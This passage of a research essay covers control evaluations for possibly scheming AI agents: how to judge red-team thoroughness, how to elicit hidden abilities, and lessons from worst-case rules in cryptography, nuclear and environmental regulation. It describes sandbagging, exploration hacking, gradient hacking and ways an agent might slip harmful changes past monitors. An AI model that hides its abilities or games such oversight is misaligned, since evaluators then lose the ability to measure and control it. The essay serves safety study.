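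One way to get evidence of a red team's ability is to plant weaknesses for it to find. On the AXRP podcast, Shlegeris suggests using planted examples about once a day to test the people who review an AI's flagged actions, and the same idea would work on a red team. Someone outside the team secretly weakens the test safeguards in, say, twenty ways, and the evaluators count how many the team finds. If it finds eighteen, and a trusted model working alone finds four, the team has an advantage that others can verify. The evaluators should also check whether the model found any weakness that the team missed, because even one matters more than the difference between the totals.

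Ecologists have another method, which they use to estimate how many fish are in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice. Suppose two red teams work separately. One finds twenty serious strategies and the other finds fifteen, and twelve appear on both lists. If the searches were independent and every strategy was equally easy to find, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The teams have found 23 strategies between them, so about two are missing. If only three had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and 68 would be missing.

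Real red teams meet neither condition. They have read the same papers and will find the same obvious strategies first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A strategy that no human would think of cannot appear on either list. A large overlap is therefore only modest evidence for stopping, but a small one is a very good reason to keep searching.

An overlap between teams' findings is stronger evidence when the teams are more varied. *what are the bottlenecks preventing 10x-100x scaling of Control Evaluations?*, a forum post, expresses doubt about the safety margins that companies get from internal tests alone. Its author would feel more confident if thousands of people built attackers while thousands of others proposed safeguards, perhaps at a hackers' convention. They would find many strategies that a dozen employees would miss. They would probably also publish those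 strategies, and the next model might learn about them in training. A company would therefore want to run its final test with safeguards that the participants had not seen.

*Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* proposes rating red and blue teams by a method that predicts how any red team would do against any blue team. If an older study's attackers had a much lower rating than newer ones, readers would know that the study had made its safeguards look too good. The ratings would also show unexpected results, such as attackers that consistently do worse than predicted against a monitor built from the same model. But the ratings compare red teams with one another, so the top-rated team could still be weaker than the scheming model unless the comparison includes what models can do by themselves.

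Evaluators could reasonably stop searching if the red team had found nearly all the planted weaknesses, including some devised by people or models unlike its own members, and if separate teams kept finding the same strategies. Another month of work should also have barely raised the best success rate, and the developer should be able to show that its agents could not do research in secret. To cover strategies very different from human ones, evaluators would also need safeguards that work whatever the method, or a wide margin between the red team's result and the acceptable limit. They should set these thresholds before the search begins, because a company with a release date has an incentive to decide that the search has gone on long enough. The draft relies on institutions to give red teams an incentive to find every realistic failure, because "we don't yet have an airtight evaluation standard".

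Any such decision holds only for stated conditions. *Control evaluations for safety cases* calls these conditions the *design basis*, a term from engineering. A manufacturer rates a lift for a certain load, and the building's owner must not exceed it. A developer might similarly state the largest number of tasks its agents may do and how much further training the model may receive. The draft suggests a new control evaluation whenever the effective computing power used in training has grown fourfold, with less intensive capability tests at every 1.25-fold increase, so about six of these tests fall between full evaluations. If one reveals an unexpected jump, the developer pauses and the red team starts again.

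## Whether training can reveal what a model is able to do

Capability tests run between control evaluations warn of a jump in capability only if the model shows what it can do. The control evaluation itself has the same limitation. Its rules can give the attacker a plan, full knowledge of the safeguards and weeks of rehearsal, but the model under test still has to carry out the plan, and it may deliberately underperform.

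Evaluators can't avoid this problem, because they have to measure execution on the suspect model itself. A trusted model will try its best, but it is usually weaker than the suspect, so its failures are poor evidence about what the suspect could do. If a person performs the steps, the test measures the person's ability, not the model's. If evaluators assume perfect execution, almost every useful agent fails the evaluation.

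### Why a low score is hard to interpret

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A model that fails when asked may still possess the ability, and nobody can try every prompt to rule this out.

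A test that only prompts the model therefore gives a lower bound on its ability, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out. A control evaluation needs an upper bound. If the library's agent removes an entry unnoticed in 5 of 100 attempts, the evaluators know it can succeed about 5% of the time, but they can't rule out that it could succeed 40% of the time.

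Researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could tell it from inability. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless a password appeared in the prompt. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find those two without training the models. It identified one, missed the other and wrongly labeled the remaining three models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

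Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters less in a control evaluation, where evaluators can report the higher score without deciding whether the model was unwilling before or just badly prompted. However, over-elicitation may make that score too high.

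### The limit that demonstrations set

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate demonstrations of good work. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, it should bring out a model's ability up to the quality of the demonstrations or the model's capacity to imitate them, whichever is lower.

Suppose evaluators train a model on grandmasters' moves to find out how well it can play chess. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster afterwards, it was probably below that level to begin with, so the evaluators have an upper bound on its ability. If it plays as well as a grandmaster, they learn only that it is at least that good. It may have been superhuman all along, because the examples gave it no reason to play any better.

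Greenblatt and colleagues found both limits in models they had trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model could not imitate them well, more demonstrations did not bring its performance up to the hidden level. Models trained on a weaker model's answers outperformed that weaker model but did not recover all of their hidden performance.

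A model that works best with methods unlike a human's, which a red team might miss, may also do worse when trained on human demonstrations. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to work at a human pace might do worse than one left to its own methods. The chess result would then show how well the model plays when it imitates people, which could be below its best.

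Evaluators also need demonstrations of the right task. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one kind of problem often recovered hidden performance on others. Taylor and colleagues, whose red team tried to defeat the evaluators, found that demonstrations of tasks on which the models were not sandbagging did not help. It is safer to demonstrate the ability being tested, with enough variety to cover the situations in the test.

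A model could conceivably interfere with supervised training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Evan Hubinger says he thinks this is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust supervised training until models are well beyond human ability. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* supports his view for current models by comparing them with engineers who deliberately build models to resist retraining. The engineers control the whole training process, yet several hundred steps of further training can consistently undo one of their methods. A model has fewer ways to influence its training, so it should find resisting retraining harder. The post acknowledges that the engineers' methods may not be very good yet.

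### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model makes many attempts, the evaluators score them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can therefore surpass every human example, as the Go program AlphaGo did by learning from games it played against itself.

The method therefore suits tasks that people can check but not perform. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023). Suppose that nobody present knows how to break into a certain computer, and only someone who had done so could make a blue banana appear on its screen. The people present could tell whether a model had succeeded, even though they couldn't show it how. Carlsmith hypothesizes that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods could get a model to do such a task if it is able to, as long as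 the model is not wildly superhuman.

He was unsure whether this is true. One reason to believe it is that the model already has the knowledge, and every score pushes it to use what it knows. But evaluators can't reward a success that the model never produces. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten successes for training to reinforce. If it succeeds once in ten million, there is a 99.9% chance that 10,000 attempts will produce none. The score then stays at zero, just as it would if the model were incapable.

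### Exploration hacking

A model might produce that zero on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to mean that a model strategically changes what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result of training.

An evaluation that follows every worst-case rule could then understate the risk. Suppose the library's agent would succeed 4% of the time in deployment, where it would have to make its own plan, and the red team's better plan would triple that to 12%. If the agent holds back throughout the training and the test, it might succeed only 2% of the time with the better plan. The evaluators would report 2% as a conservative estimate, although the true risk is 4%.

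Jang and colleagues found that models could keep an ability hidden throughout reinforcement learning, but that supervised training on good examples quickly recovered it. The researchers had trained the models to behave this way, and they tested only one model series and one reinforcement learning method. The models were also small by current standards, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The study shows that models can resist reinforcement learning in this way, but not how often a scheming model would do so or whether a larger model would be as easy to correct.

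Redwood Research expects exploration hacking to be hardest to prevent when a model already knows which actions it wants to avoid. It is less worried about models that deliberately fail to learn something new, because a model that doesn't know what works is likely to try it by accident. Control evaluations face the harder case, because evaluators need to find skills that the agent already has and could soon use against the safeguards.

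### Combining the two methods

Evaluators can train a model on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, which Hubinger suggests for tasks that people can do only badly. The demonstrations get the model to succeed on some attempts, and reinforcement learning then rewards better ones. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even simple reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance this way, provided the demonstrations were good enough.

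Hubinger and Carlsmith both see another advantage in the combination. If a model refuses to do a task that people can demonstrate, supervised training may change its behaviour, and perhaps its aims. A model that can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate may decide that holding back is too dangerous. Carlsmith points out that the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of the training, would then be preventing the sandbagging. Evaluators who follow the worst-case rule can't easily use this argument, because it depends on the model not knowing what their staff can demonstrate.

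### Which abilities a procedure can bound

Evaluators can bound an ability most reliably when they can check every attempt and people can demonstrate success in nearly every situation. Suppose the library wants to know how often its agent could get a harmful change past the screening software. The evaluators choose 100 test entries, and people with the staff manual and plenty of time find a way past the software for 80 of them. The evaluators then train the agent on successful demonstrations for other, similar entries. After training, the agent succeeds on 30 of the 80 and none of the remaining 20.

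The agent's measured success rate on the 100 tasks is 30%. It failed all 20 of the tasks that nobody could demonstrate, and it may have been unable to do them or may have been holding back. Counting those 20 as successes raises the rate to 50%. The evaluators can report 50% as an upper bound without judging whether the agent was holding back on those 20, as long as the demonstrations brought out everything it could do on the other 80.

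If people had found a way past the software for only 10 of the 100 entries, the same calculation would give a bound of at least 90%, which is useless. In that case, the evaluators would do better to help the people who write the demonstrations. Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week on an action that an agent produces in five minutes. With extra time, people may be able to demonstrate a task that they could otherwise only check.

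Other abilities are harder to check. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes models that hide dangerous abilities from those that hold back on safety work, such as looking for flaws in code. An overseer usually judges safety work without knowing the right answer, so training can only reward what the overseer notices. The library would face this problem if it relied on an untrusted model to watch the agent, because nobody would know how many harmful changes a better-motivated monitor would have found. The library could check part of the monitor's work by planting known errors.

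| Ability | What training can establish | What evaluators must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable, with good demonstrations | An upper bound, if the model falls short of the demonstrations | It has no much better method of its own and cannot interfere with supervised training |
| Checkable, without good demonstrations | That the model can do at least what it shows | It tries the best actions it knows |
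| Not reliably checkable | How well the model satisfies the overseer | The overseer would recognise better work |

Evaluators can follow a nearly mechanical procedure only in the first class. They still need some confidence about the model's own methods, but they don't have to decide whether it was trying when they first tested it. In the other two classes, a low score supports a safety case only if evaluators can also argue that the model was unable or unlikely to hold back.

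### An experiment on weaker demonstrations

Researchers could narrow the second class by finding out how good demonstrations have to be. Jang and colleagues leave open whether examples from weaker trusted models, or from easier tasks, would recover an ability as well as full demonstrations do. An experiment could start with models whose hidden abilities researchers have measured. A separate team, without knowing those results, would train the models on demonstrations of varying quality, then use reinforcement learning, and estimate what each model can do.

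Suppose a model's hidden success rate is 60%. Training it on demonstrations that succeed 50% of the time might recover all of it, while demonstrations that succeed 30% of the time might recover 55%, and those that succeed 5% of the time only 10%. If other models gave similar results, evaluators would know roughly how far they could extrapolate beyond human examples and how much margin to add. If results varied widely, they would have to keep assuming that the model was trying.

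The experiment should include honest models that lack the ability, to show how often the training teaches it to them. It should also include models that underperform for different reasons, since researchers have so far relied mostly on models they trained to underperform. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples could do much to show that the cause makes little difference. But no such experiment could cover abilities that researchers have never managed to observe, because they would have no hidden success rate to compare with the team's estimate.

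## What other fields learned from worst-case rules

Engineers and regulators in other fields have also had to write rules about dangers they could not measure. Several fields adopted worst-case rules decades ago, and some revised them after years of use. Their experience is evidence about whether a worst-case rule removes judgment.

### Assuming that the enemy knows the system

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch-born cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Shlegeris uses the comparison with cryptography in his defence of conservative assumptions for Redwood Research. He also quotes the security researcher Steven Bellovin, who had heard from a former American official that the standard assumption was that serial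 number 1 of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system. He did so because the assumption made the mathematics tractable, because it was "pessimistic and hence safe", and because he thought it realistic in the long run, since the enemy would eventually find out. The assumption still leaves room for the enemy to be uncertain about the cipher. If the enemy does not know which of three types the sender uses, the choice of type can be treated as part of the key, so that the enemy knows only the list of types.

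Designers who follow this rule no longer have to guess how much the enemy has learnt. The rule works well for ciphers because the system and the key are clearly separate. In the library, the nearest thing to a key is the random choice of which changes the librarians will review. Evaluators can assume the agent knows that librarians check one change in fifty without assuming it knows which ones. But they would still have to decide whether the red team may know about a librarian's habits, such as approving nearly everything on Friday afternoons.

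Shannon also had to rely on some judgments. His theory assumes that the enemy knows how likely each message and each key is, and he asked how anyone could check such estimates. He thought that estimates for a message between Martian invaders would be too uncertain to mean anything. In practical cryptography, only extreme errors matter much, because the important quantities depend on logarithms. Shannon calculated that about 30 intercepted letters are enough to solve a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. If half the possible keys were never used, his formula would lower that number by less than half a letter. Control evaluations are more sensitive to error, because if the red team's success rate is half of what the real model's would be, the estimate of risk is also half of what it should be.

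Shlegeris concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since a developer may be able to control what its models learn much better than the United States could control what reached the Kremlin. Shannon's point about the long run is also weaker for an agent that works for a month under safeguards that the developer then changes. Caution also takes almost no extra work in cryptography, where adding one digit to the key gives the enemy ten times as many keys to try. By contrast, a library that wants to review twice as many changes needs twice as many hours of librarians' time.

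### Defending against a specified threat

Researchers who design control evaluations also borrow from security inspections at nuclear power plants. Inspectors consider specific attacks, such as a vehicle bomb on land combined with one on the water, and a red team carries out modified parts of them using as much of the plant's real equipment as possible. They usually don't stage a real attack on a running reactor.

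A specified threat is weaker than the worst case, because no plant could hold off an army. Once a regulator has written the specification, operators and inspectors no longer have to argue at each plant about how strong the attackers would be. Someone still has to decide what goes into it, but only once for the whole industry. AISI's control levels could serve the same purpose for AI if developers agreed on what the red team may do at each level.

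People who write a specification for human attackers can draw on past crimes, and the people who play the attackers have every reason to try hard. Evaluators have no comparable record of attacks by scheming models, and the model they test may hold back.

### A worst case without limits

In 1978 the US Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees how federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their projects, required agencies to publish a "worst case analysis" if they wanted to go ahead with a project when important information was unobtainable or exorbitantly expensive to obtain. The analysis had to indicate how likely the worst case was. Yost (1983) defended the rule in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* and called its basic requirements simple.

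The Council proposed dropping the requirement in the Federal Register (1985), the US government's official journal. It found nothing in the record to explain why it had chosen a worst case analysis, but the apparent purpose was to stop agencies from ignoring uncertain harms. The rule took away their discretion to do so, but they then had to decide which case was the worst. The risk researcher Paul Slovic told the Council it was not surprising that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis", and critics pointed out that any scenario can be made worse by adding another misfortune.

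In 1984 a court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to prepare a worst-case analysis that assumed certain herbicides used on federal forest land caused cancer in people. The Bureau had argued that the analysis would be guesswork because no credible data showed that the herbicides could cause cancer at any dose.

The Council first tried to limit the rule to harms above some minimum probability. Several commenters objected that agencies would then neglect unlikely disasters, and the Council withdrew the idea. It then asked for comments on the rule itself and received 161, including 68 from business and industry and 33 from public interest groups. Most of the comments reported problems with the rule.

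The Council rescinded the worst-case rule in the Federal Register (1986), arguing that it could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to disclose what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted methods. They also had to consider unlikely catastrophes, provided the analysis had credible scientific support and satisfied the "rule of reason", which the Council described as a judicial device for preserving common sense.

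So agencies now had to decide what was credible instead of what was worst. The Council refused to define credible evidence narrowly or to prescribe a method, because the projects varied too much. *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, supports the change and describes the new test as a qualitative probability threshold, meaning that agencies had to exclude harms that were too improbable but were given no numerical cutoff. The Council also stopped requiring agencies to say how likely a harm was, though it encouraged them to do so when they had reliable data.

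O'Meara (1989), in *Worst Case Analysis*, recounts how one federal appeals court kept ordering worst case analyses after the repeal because it believed earlier court decisions already required them. The Council disagreed, maintaining that it had created the requirement itself.

The inequality behind the worst-case rule in AI control uses the highest success rate among the strategies open to the model. A maximum means little unless we know which cases it covers, and the Council never said which misfortunes an agency could leave out. A plan-conservative control evaluation is better defined, because the safeguards stay fixed and a strategy counts only as far as the model can carry it out on new inputs. Imagining a cleverer attack is therefore not enough to raise the estimate. But evaluators face the Council's problem if they try to allow for abilities that nobody has managed to elicit, because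 they can always imagine a stranger ability.

AI control also has more reason than forestry to take the worst case seriously, because a scheming model would be looking for it, and the better the model plans, the closer it will get. A herbicide isn't trying to cause cancer, so its worst case may be extremely unlikely.

### Best estimates beside prescribed models

If a pipe breaks and a nuclear reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to keep the fuel from overheating. Plant owners in the United States must show by calculation that it would. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission prescribed conservative methods for this calculation in a document called Appendix K, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over a year later. Owners had to assume, for example, that the reactor was running at 102% power. Because the methods were prescribed, neither the owner nor the regulator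 had to decide which account of the accident was most realistic.

Years of experiments showed that the fuel's metal casing would stay much cooler than these calculations implied. In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC said the large safety margins had served the public well in 1974, when engineers knew much less. By 1988 the margins were restricting some reactors unnecessarily, making electricity more expensive and possibly leading to worse cooling systems. One commenter saw nothing wrong with large margins and thought the change was only about saving money. The NRC replied that the unnecessary margin used up resources that could do more for safety elsewhere.

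The new rule let owners calculate what would realistically happen, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the safety limits. The NRC accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. The limits did not change. According to an advisory committee's letter to the NRC, they included a maximum casing temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

Realistic calculations required more judgment than the prescribed ones. The NRC admitted that nobody could determine the probability with complete mathematical rigour, and it asked owners to state their simplifying assumptions so it could judge whether they were reasonable. Its guide listed acceptable models, but owners still had to justify them to NRC staff for each plant.

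Several commenters had pointed out that it would be unfair to make owners pay for a realistic analysis that gained them nothing, so the NRC kept Appendix K as an alternative. When the NRC amended Appendix K in 2000, it reported that most evaluations still relied on the appendix. Many owners evidently preferred a simple rule with a large margin to a realistic estimate they would have to defend.

Even the prescribed methods required some judgment. Under some conditions, one formula in Appendix K turned out to overstate how fast heat leaves the fuel, which made the reactor look safer than it was. The Federal Register notice removed this formula from the list but let owners keep it in models the NRC had already approved. Comparisons with the NRC's own realistic computer programs had shown that those models were still very cautious overall. Owners would lose this permission if they changed a model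 in ways that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

The NRC also used 50°F as the threshold above which owners had to report errors within 30 days, and conceded that its justification was "largely judgmental". Owners had to add up the sizes of their errors, so an error of 40°F upward and another of 40°F downward counted as 80°F instead of canceling out. The reason was that two large mistakes cast doubt on a model even if its final answer barely changes. Control evaluators could usefully add up errors the same way when they correct a detector or a definition of harm.

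A control evaluation can likewise be too cautious in one part and not cautious enough in another, as when the library's agent held back while carrying out the red team's better plan. The NRC could check that its approved models were cautious overall by comparing them with realistic calculations, but evaluators have no such calculation of what a scheming model would do.

Control evaluators can't count on experiments in the way the NRC could. Water carries heat away from reactor fuel in the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it, so more tests brought the NRC closer to the truth. A scheming model could give the same misleading result in every test. The NRC's example is therefore a good argument for replacing worst-case assumptions with measurements when the model has no influence over the result, such as how many changes the librarians really review, but a much weaker argument for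 doing so with the model's ability to plan.

### Defaults and the evidence needed to overturn them

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often has to estimate the cancer risk from a small dose of a chemical when it has evidence only about large doses. It fills such gaps with "default options", general assumptions it makes when nobody knows which scientific model is right. One default is that at low doses the risk is proportional to the dose. The main alternative is that the chemical does no harm below some threshold dose.

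In 1994 a National Research Council committee examined these defaults in its report *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. Its chapter on principles, "Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment", says the EPA acted reasonably in adopting them. Under the no-threshold default, anyone who believes in a threshold has to provide the evidence for it. Without defaults, officials might choose a model according to whether regulating the substance was politically feasible. Shlegeris wants worst-case assumptions partly for the same reason, to stop developers from choosing whichever evidence suits them.

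But the EPA could depart from its defaults if it had adequate evidence. The committee warned that without principles to guide them, these departures could become as arbitrary as the choices the defaults were supposed to prevent. It failed to agree on the principles. It debated whether the EPA should prefer plausible models that seldom underestimate the risk or the estimate most likely to be true. It concluded that the choice depended on policy judgments, declined to recommend either, and printed papers by members who disagreed.

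Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, compares the problem to catching a plane. A traveller who may face a 20-minute queue at the ticket desk or none at all will not plan for the average, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting for it. In a paper in the same National Academies report, Roger McClellan and Warner North accepted that the EPA's defaults were already plausible and protective, but doubted that plausible conservatism would be a useful standard for deciding when to depart from one. McClellan later joined two lawyers in a critique of the defaults. Barnard, McClellan and Morgan (2001) trace the defaults to the unusual conditions of the early 1970s, when the EPA was new, President Nixon had declared a war on cancer, and experimental methods were at an early stage.

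The defaults therefore settled which model the EPA should start with, but not how much evidence should be needed to depart from it. A developer who argues that its agent plans badly is asking for the same kind of departure. If the library's evaluators start by assuming that the agent knows which changes the librarians review, they should decide before testing what evidence would make them drop that assumption. They might, for example, require 200 failed trials after training on good demonstrations. They also have to be stricter than the EPA because an agent, unlike a chemical, can pretend to be harmless.

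The committee did agree to recommend that the EPA start with an inexpensive screening method that errs on the side of caution, and gather better data only where the decision required it. The law listed 189 hazardous air pollutants, far more than the agency could study in full. Evaluators can use the worst-case rule as a similar screen and gather evidence for a less cautious assumption only if the agent fails, which limits judgment to the cases where it might change the decision.

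### When cautious assumptions multiply

Finkel favours caution but objects to estimates that are more cautious than anyone intended. An assessor may aim for the 95th percentile, which leaves a 5% chance that the true risk is higher, and end up at the 99.9th. This can easily happen when an estimate multiplies several cautious figures together.

Suppose the risk from the library's agent is the product of three uncertain factors: how often it meets a chance to do harm, how often it notices the chance, and how often the safeguards then fail. The evaluators set each factor at its 95th percentile. Assume that the factors are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that each logarithm has the same standard deviation σ. On the logarithmic scale, each cautious figure is 1.645σ above the middle, so the three together are 3 × 1.645σ above it. But the standard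 deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, because a high value of one factor often coincides with a low value of another. The estimate is therefore

(3 × 1.645σ) / (√3 × σ) ≈ 2.85

standard deviations above the middle, which is about the 99.8th percentile. The true risk has about a 0.2% chance of exceeding it, not 5%. With six such factors, the chance would be about one in 36,000.

The difference can change a decision. If the median risk is 0.1% and each of the three factors has a 95th percentile three times its median, evaluators who multiply the 95th percentiles will report a risk of 0.1% × 27 = 2.7%. The 95th percentile of the product is only about 0.67%. A library with a 1% limit would therefore reject an agent that it should have accepted at its chosen level of caution. To reach the 95th percentile overall, the evaluators should have set each factor at about its 83rd percentile.

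Multiplying three middling estimates would instead understate the risk. It gives 0.1%, but the average risk in this example is about 0.2%, because a small chance of very high values pulls the average up. Finkel thinks even a decision-maker with no special fear of underestimating the risk should use an estimate at least as high as the average.

All this assumes that the factors are independent. If they always rose and fell together, the product of the three cautious figures would be at the 95th percentile, as intended. With a correlation of 0.5 between their logarithms, it would be at about the 98th. Some correlation is likely, as it was between an agent's knowledge and its planning, but nobody knows how much. Evaluators can make every assumption cautiously without estimating the correlation, but they need an estimate to say how cautious the result is.

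Assuming that the attacker has the best possible plan is even more cautious, because it sets a factor at its maximum instead of at a high percentile. Nobody can state how much more cautious it is.

Finkel separates the *level* of conservatism, which is how unlikely the estimate is to be too low, from the *amount*, which is how far the estimate lies above the middle of the range. Better knowledge can reduce the amount without changing the level. Suppose the library studied its procedures until each factor's 95th percentile was only 1.5 times its median, with the medians unchanged. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles would then give about 0.34%, and the agent would pass under the rule that had excluded it.

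## How much of this work could be handed to AI agents

Improving this knowledge takes a lot of labour. Someone has to search for attacks, write demonstrations, plant errors, build test tasks and repeat whole evaluations with separate teams, then do much of it again when the developer trains a stronger model. AI agents could do part of this work cheaply.

Agents do best at research when software can measure progress as a number, because they can then try hundreds of ideas and keep the ones that raise it. The dispute over worst-case rules therefore affects how much evaluators can delegate. Suppose the library gives its red teaming to an AI agent and tells it to play "a realistic scheming agent". When the agent finds a stronger attack, it can't tell whether this is progress or a departure from realism, so a person has to decide. If the agent is instead told to find the attack that succeeds most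 often on new inputs, a stronger attack is always progress, and the agent can keep searching without asking anyone.

This work is harder to delegate to AI agents when the rules match the attacker to a capability profile. Software can enforce some limits, such as blocking access to the staff manual, but a person would still have to judge whether the suspect model could have thought of each clever plan.

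### Work that has a score and work that doesn't

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. For some research, they mainly check whether a number improved, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. He includes mathematics in this category because people have good methods for checking it. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people mostly have to think and argue, and no experiment settles the matter before they must decide.

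Carlsmith classifies research by whether experiments can check it, not by how hard the idea was to come up with. Relativity took an enormous conceptual leap, but he does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test it. He is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments can check. He worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of agreeing on which conceptual claims are right.

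A control evaluation involves all three kinds of work. Carlsmith considers a safety case at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different types of evidence into one assessment of risk. The table applies his categories to the main steps.

| Step | Kind of research | Score an agent could work against | What someone must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for attacks on fixed safeguards | Improving a metric | Successes per simulated deployment | Which outcomes count as harm |
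| Train the suspect model to carry out an attack | Improving a metric | Success rate on new inputs | Whether the demonstrations are good enough |
| Strengthen the safeguards | Improving a metric | Share of attacks stopped within a fixed budget | How large the budget should be |
| Reduce a detector's errors | Improving a metric | Mistakes on cases with known answers | Which cases to include |
| Make test tasks more realistic | Normal science | How often a classifier can tell them from real ones, which covers only part of the job | Which differences matter |
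| Explain why two teams' results differ | Normal science | Accuracy in predicting new runs, which covers only part of the job | Which explanations are worth testing |
| Define harm, or choose trusted models | Conceptual | None | The whole question |
| Decide that the red team has searched enough | Conceptual | None | The whole question |
| Combine the evidence in a safety case | Conceptual | None | The whole question |

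Searching, training and testing probably take most of the hours, so agents could save evaluators a lot of time without touching the conceptual steps. But a step that is scored can still involve judgment. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent doing automated red teaming must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the record of a run and how to present the results. An agent may make dozens of these choices overnight, and the evaluators may see only the final score.

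### A number now or a number later

Shlegeris distinguishes two ways control or alignment research could have a metric. Researchers may have a number today that they can try to improve and use to decide what to work on. Or they may be able to expect one later, when a developer has a model that actually poses a risk. Control first attracted him because it does much better than alignment research at offering a metric at that later point. He thinks it has a smaller advantage in offering one today.

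The later number should be better because the developer can then test the dangerous model itself, with the real safeguards, on work much like the real job. Researchers today have to use weaker models as stand-ins. Shlegeris wants them to improve safeguards against a proxy for the later evaluation, and to improve the evaluation so it is ready when developers need it.

AI agents working this year can only improve scores on this year's evaluations. They might raise the share of attacks that a safeguard stops from 70% to 95%, but that gain could vanish once the attacker is a model that plans better. If developers wait for more informative scores, the agents most capable of improving them may by then be copies of the model under suspicion, and older trusted models may not be good enough. Developers therefore have a reason to delegate early, even though early scores are poorer guides. Shlegeris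 also sets researchers the job of improving the evaluation itself, which mostly means deciding what the score should measure.

### Whether a bad metric is worse than none

Sam Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argued for a common measure of progress in *alignment auditing*, the investigation of a model for worrying behaviour or aims. Auditors look for the misalignment that control evaluators assume. Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic had built AI agents that carry out audits, and had run them many times with different tools on a model with a known hidden aim. He proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the agents' success rate on a standard set of such models. Without such a measure, he wrote, newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few prominent researchers steer the field.

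Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, strongly disagreed. He believed bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. A major scientific theory changes what is worth measuring, and he thought predicting which problems such a theory will solve is about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists had settled on a metric after Galileo, they would have lost most of the progress that followed. He wanted junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, instead of optimising a proxy somebody else had designed.

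Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was defending a particular metric, not metrics in general, and that Ngo should explain what was wrong with it. Ryan Greenblatt found the proposal reasonable overall but raised a specific objection. Current models are bad at concealing secret aims, so testers can often expose those aims through the models' behaviour, but he doesn't expect this to work on the models that worry him most. Tools that score well on today's test models might therefore be of little use later. Fabien Roger thought building good test models was the hard part, and Marks agreed. The best one available had taken an estimated 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he guessed another of similar quality would now take 1.5 to 3 months.

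This exchange was about auditing, and only some of it carries over to control. In a footnote, Marks says control research is by design much better suited to numbers, since its practitioners can say their job is to stop scheming AIs from causing harm in standard tests. Ngo's argument about new theories also has less force when a library wants to know whether its safeguards will hold next month, since the library isn't waiting for a new theory.

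His warning about bad proxies does apply to AI agents, and delegation makes the problem more serious. If the library's definition of harm accidentally includes misplaced commas, a human red team may notice after a day that it is wasting its time and ask for a better definition. An agent told to raise the score may instead spend the whole weekend refining attacks that misplace commas.

### What agents achieved in 2026

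The best evidence on delegation comes from problems where people had already chosen how to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten common failures to reduce, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and *sycophancy*, a model's habit of giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any result. It would then train a small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score from a separate evaluator.

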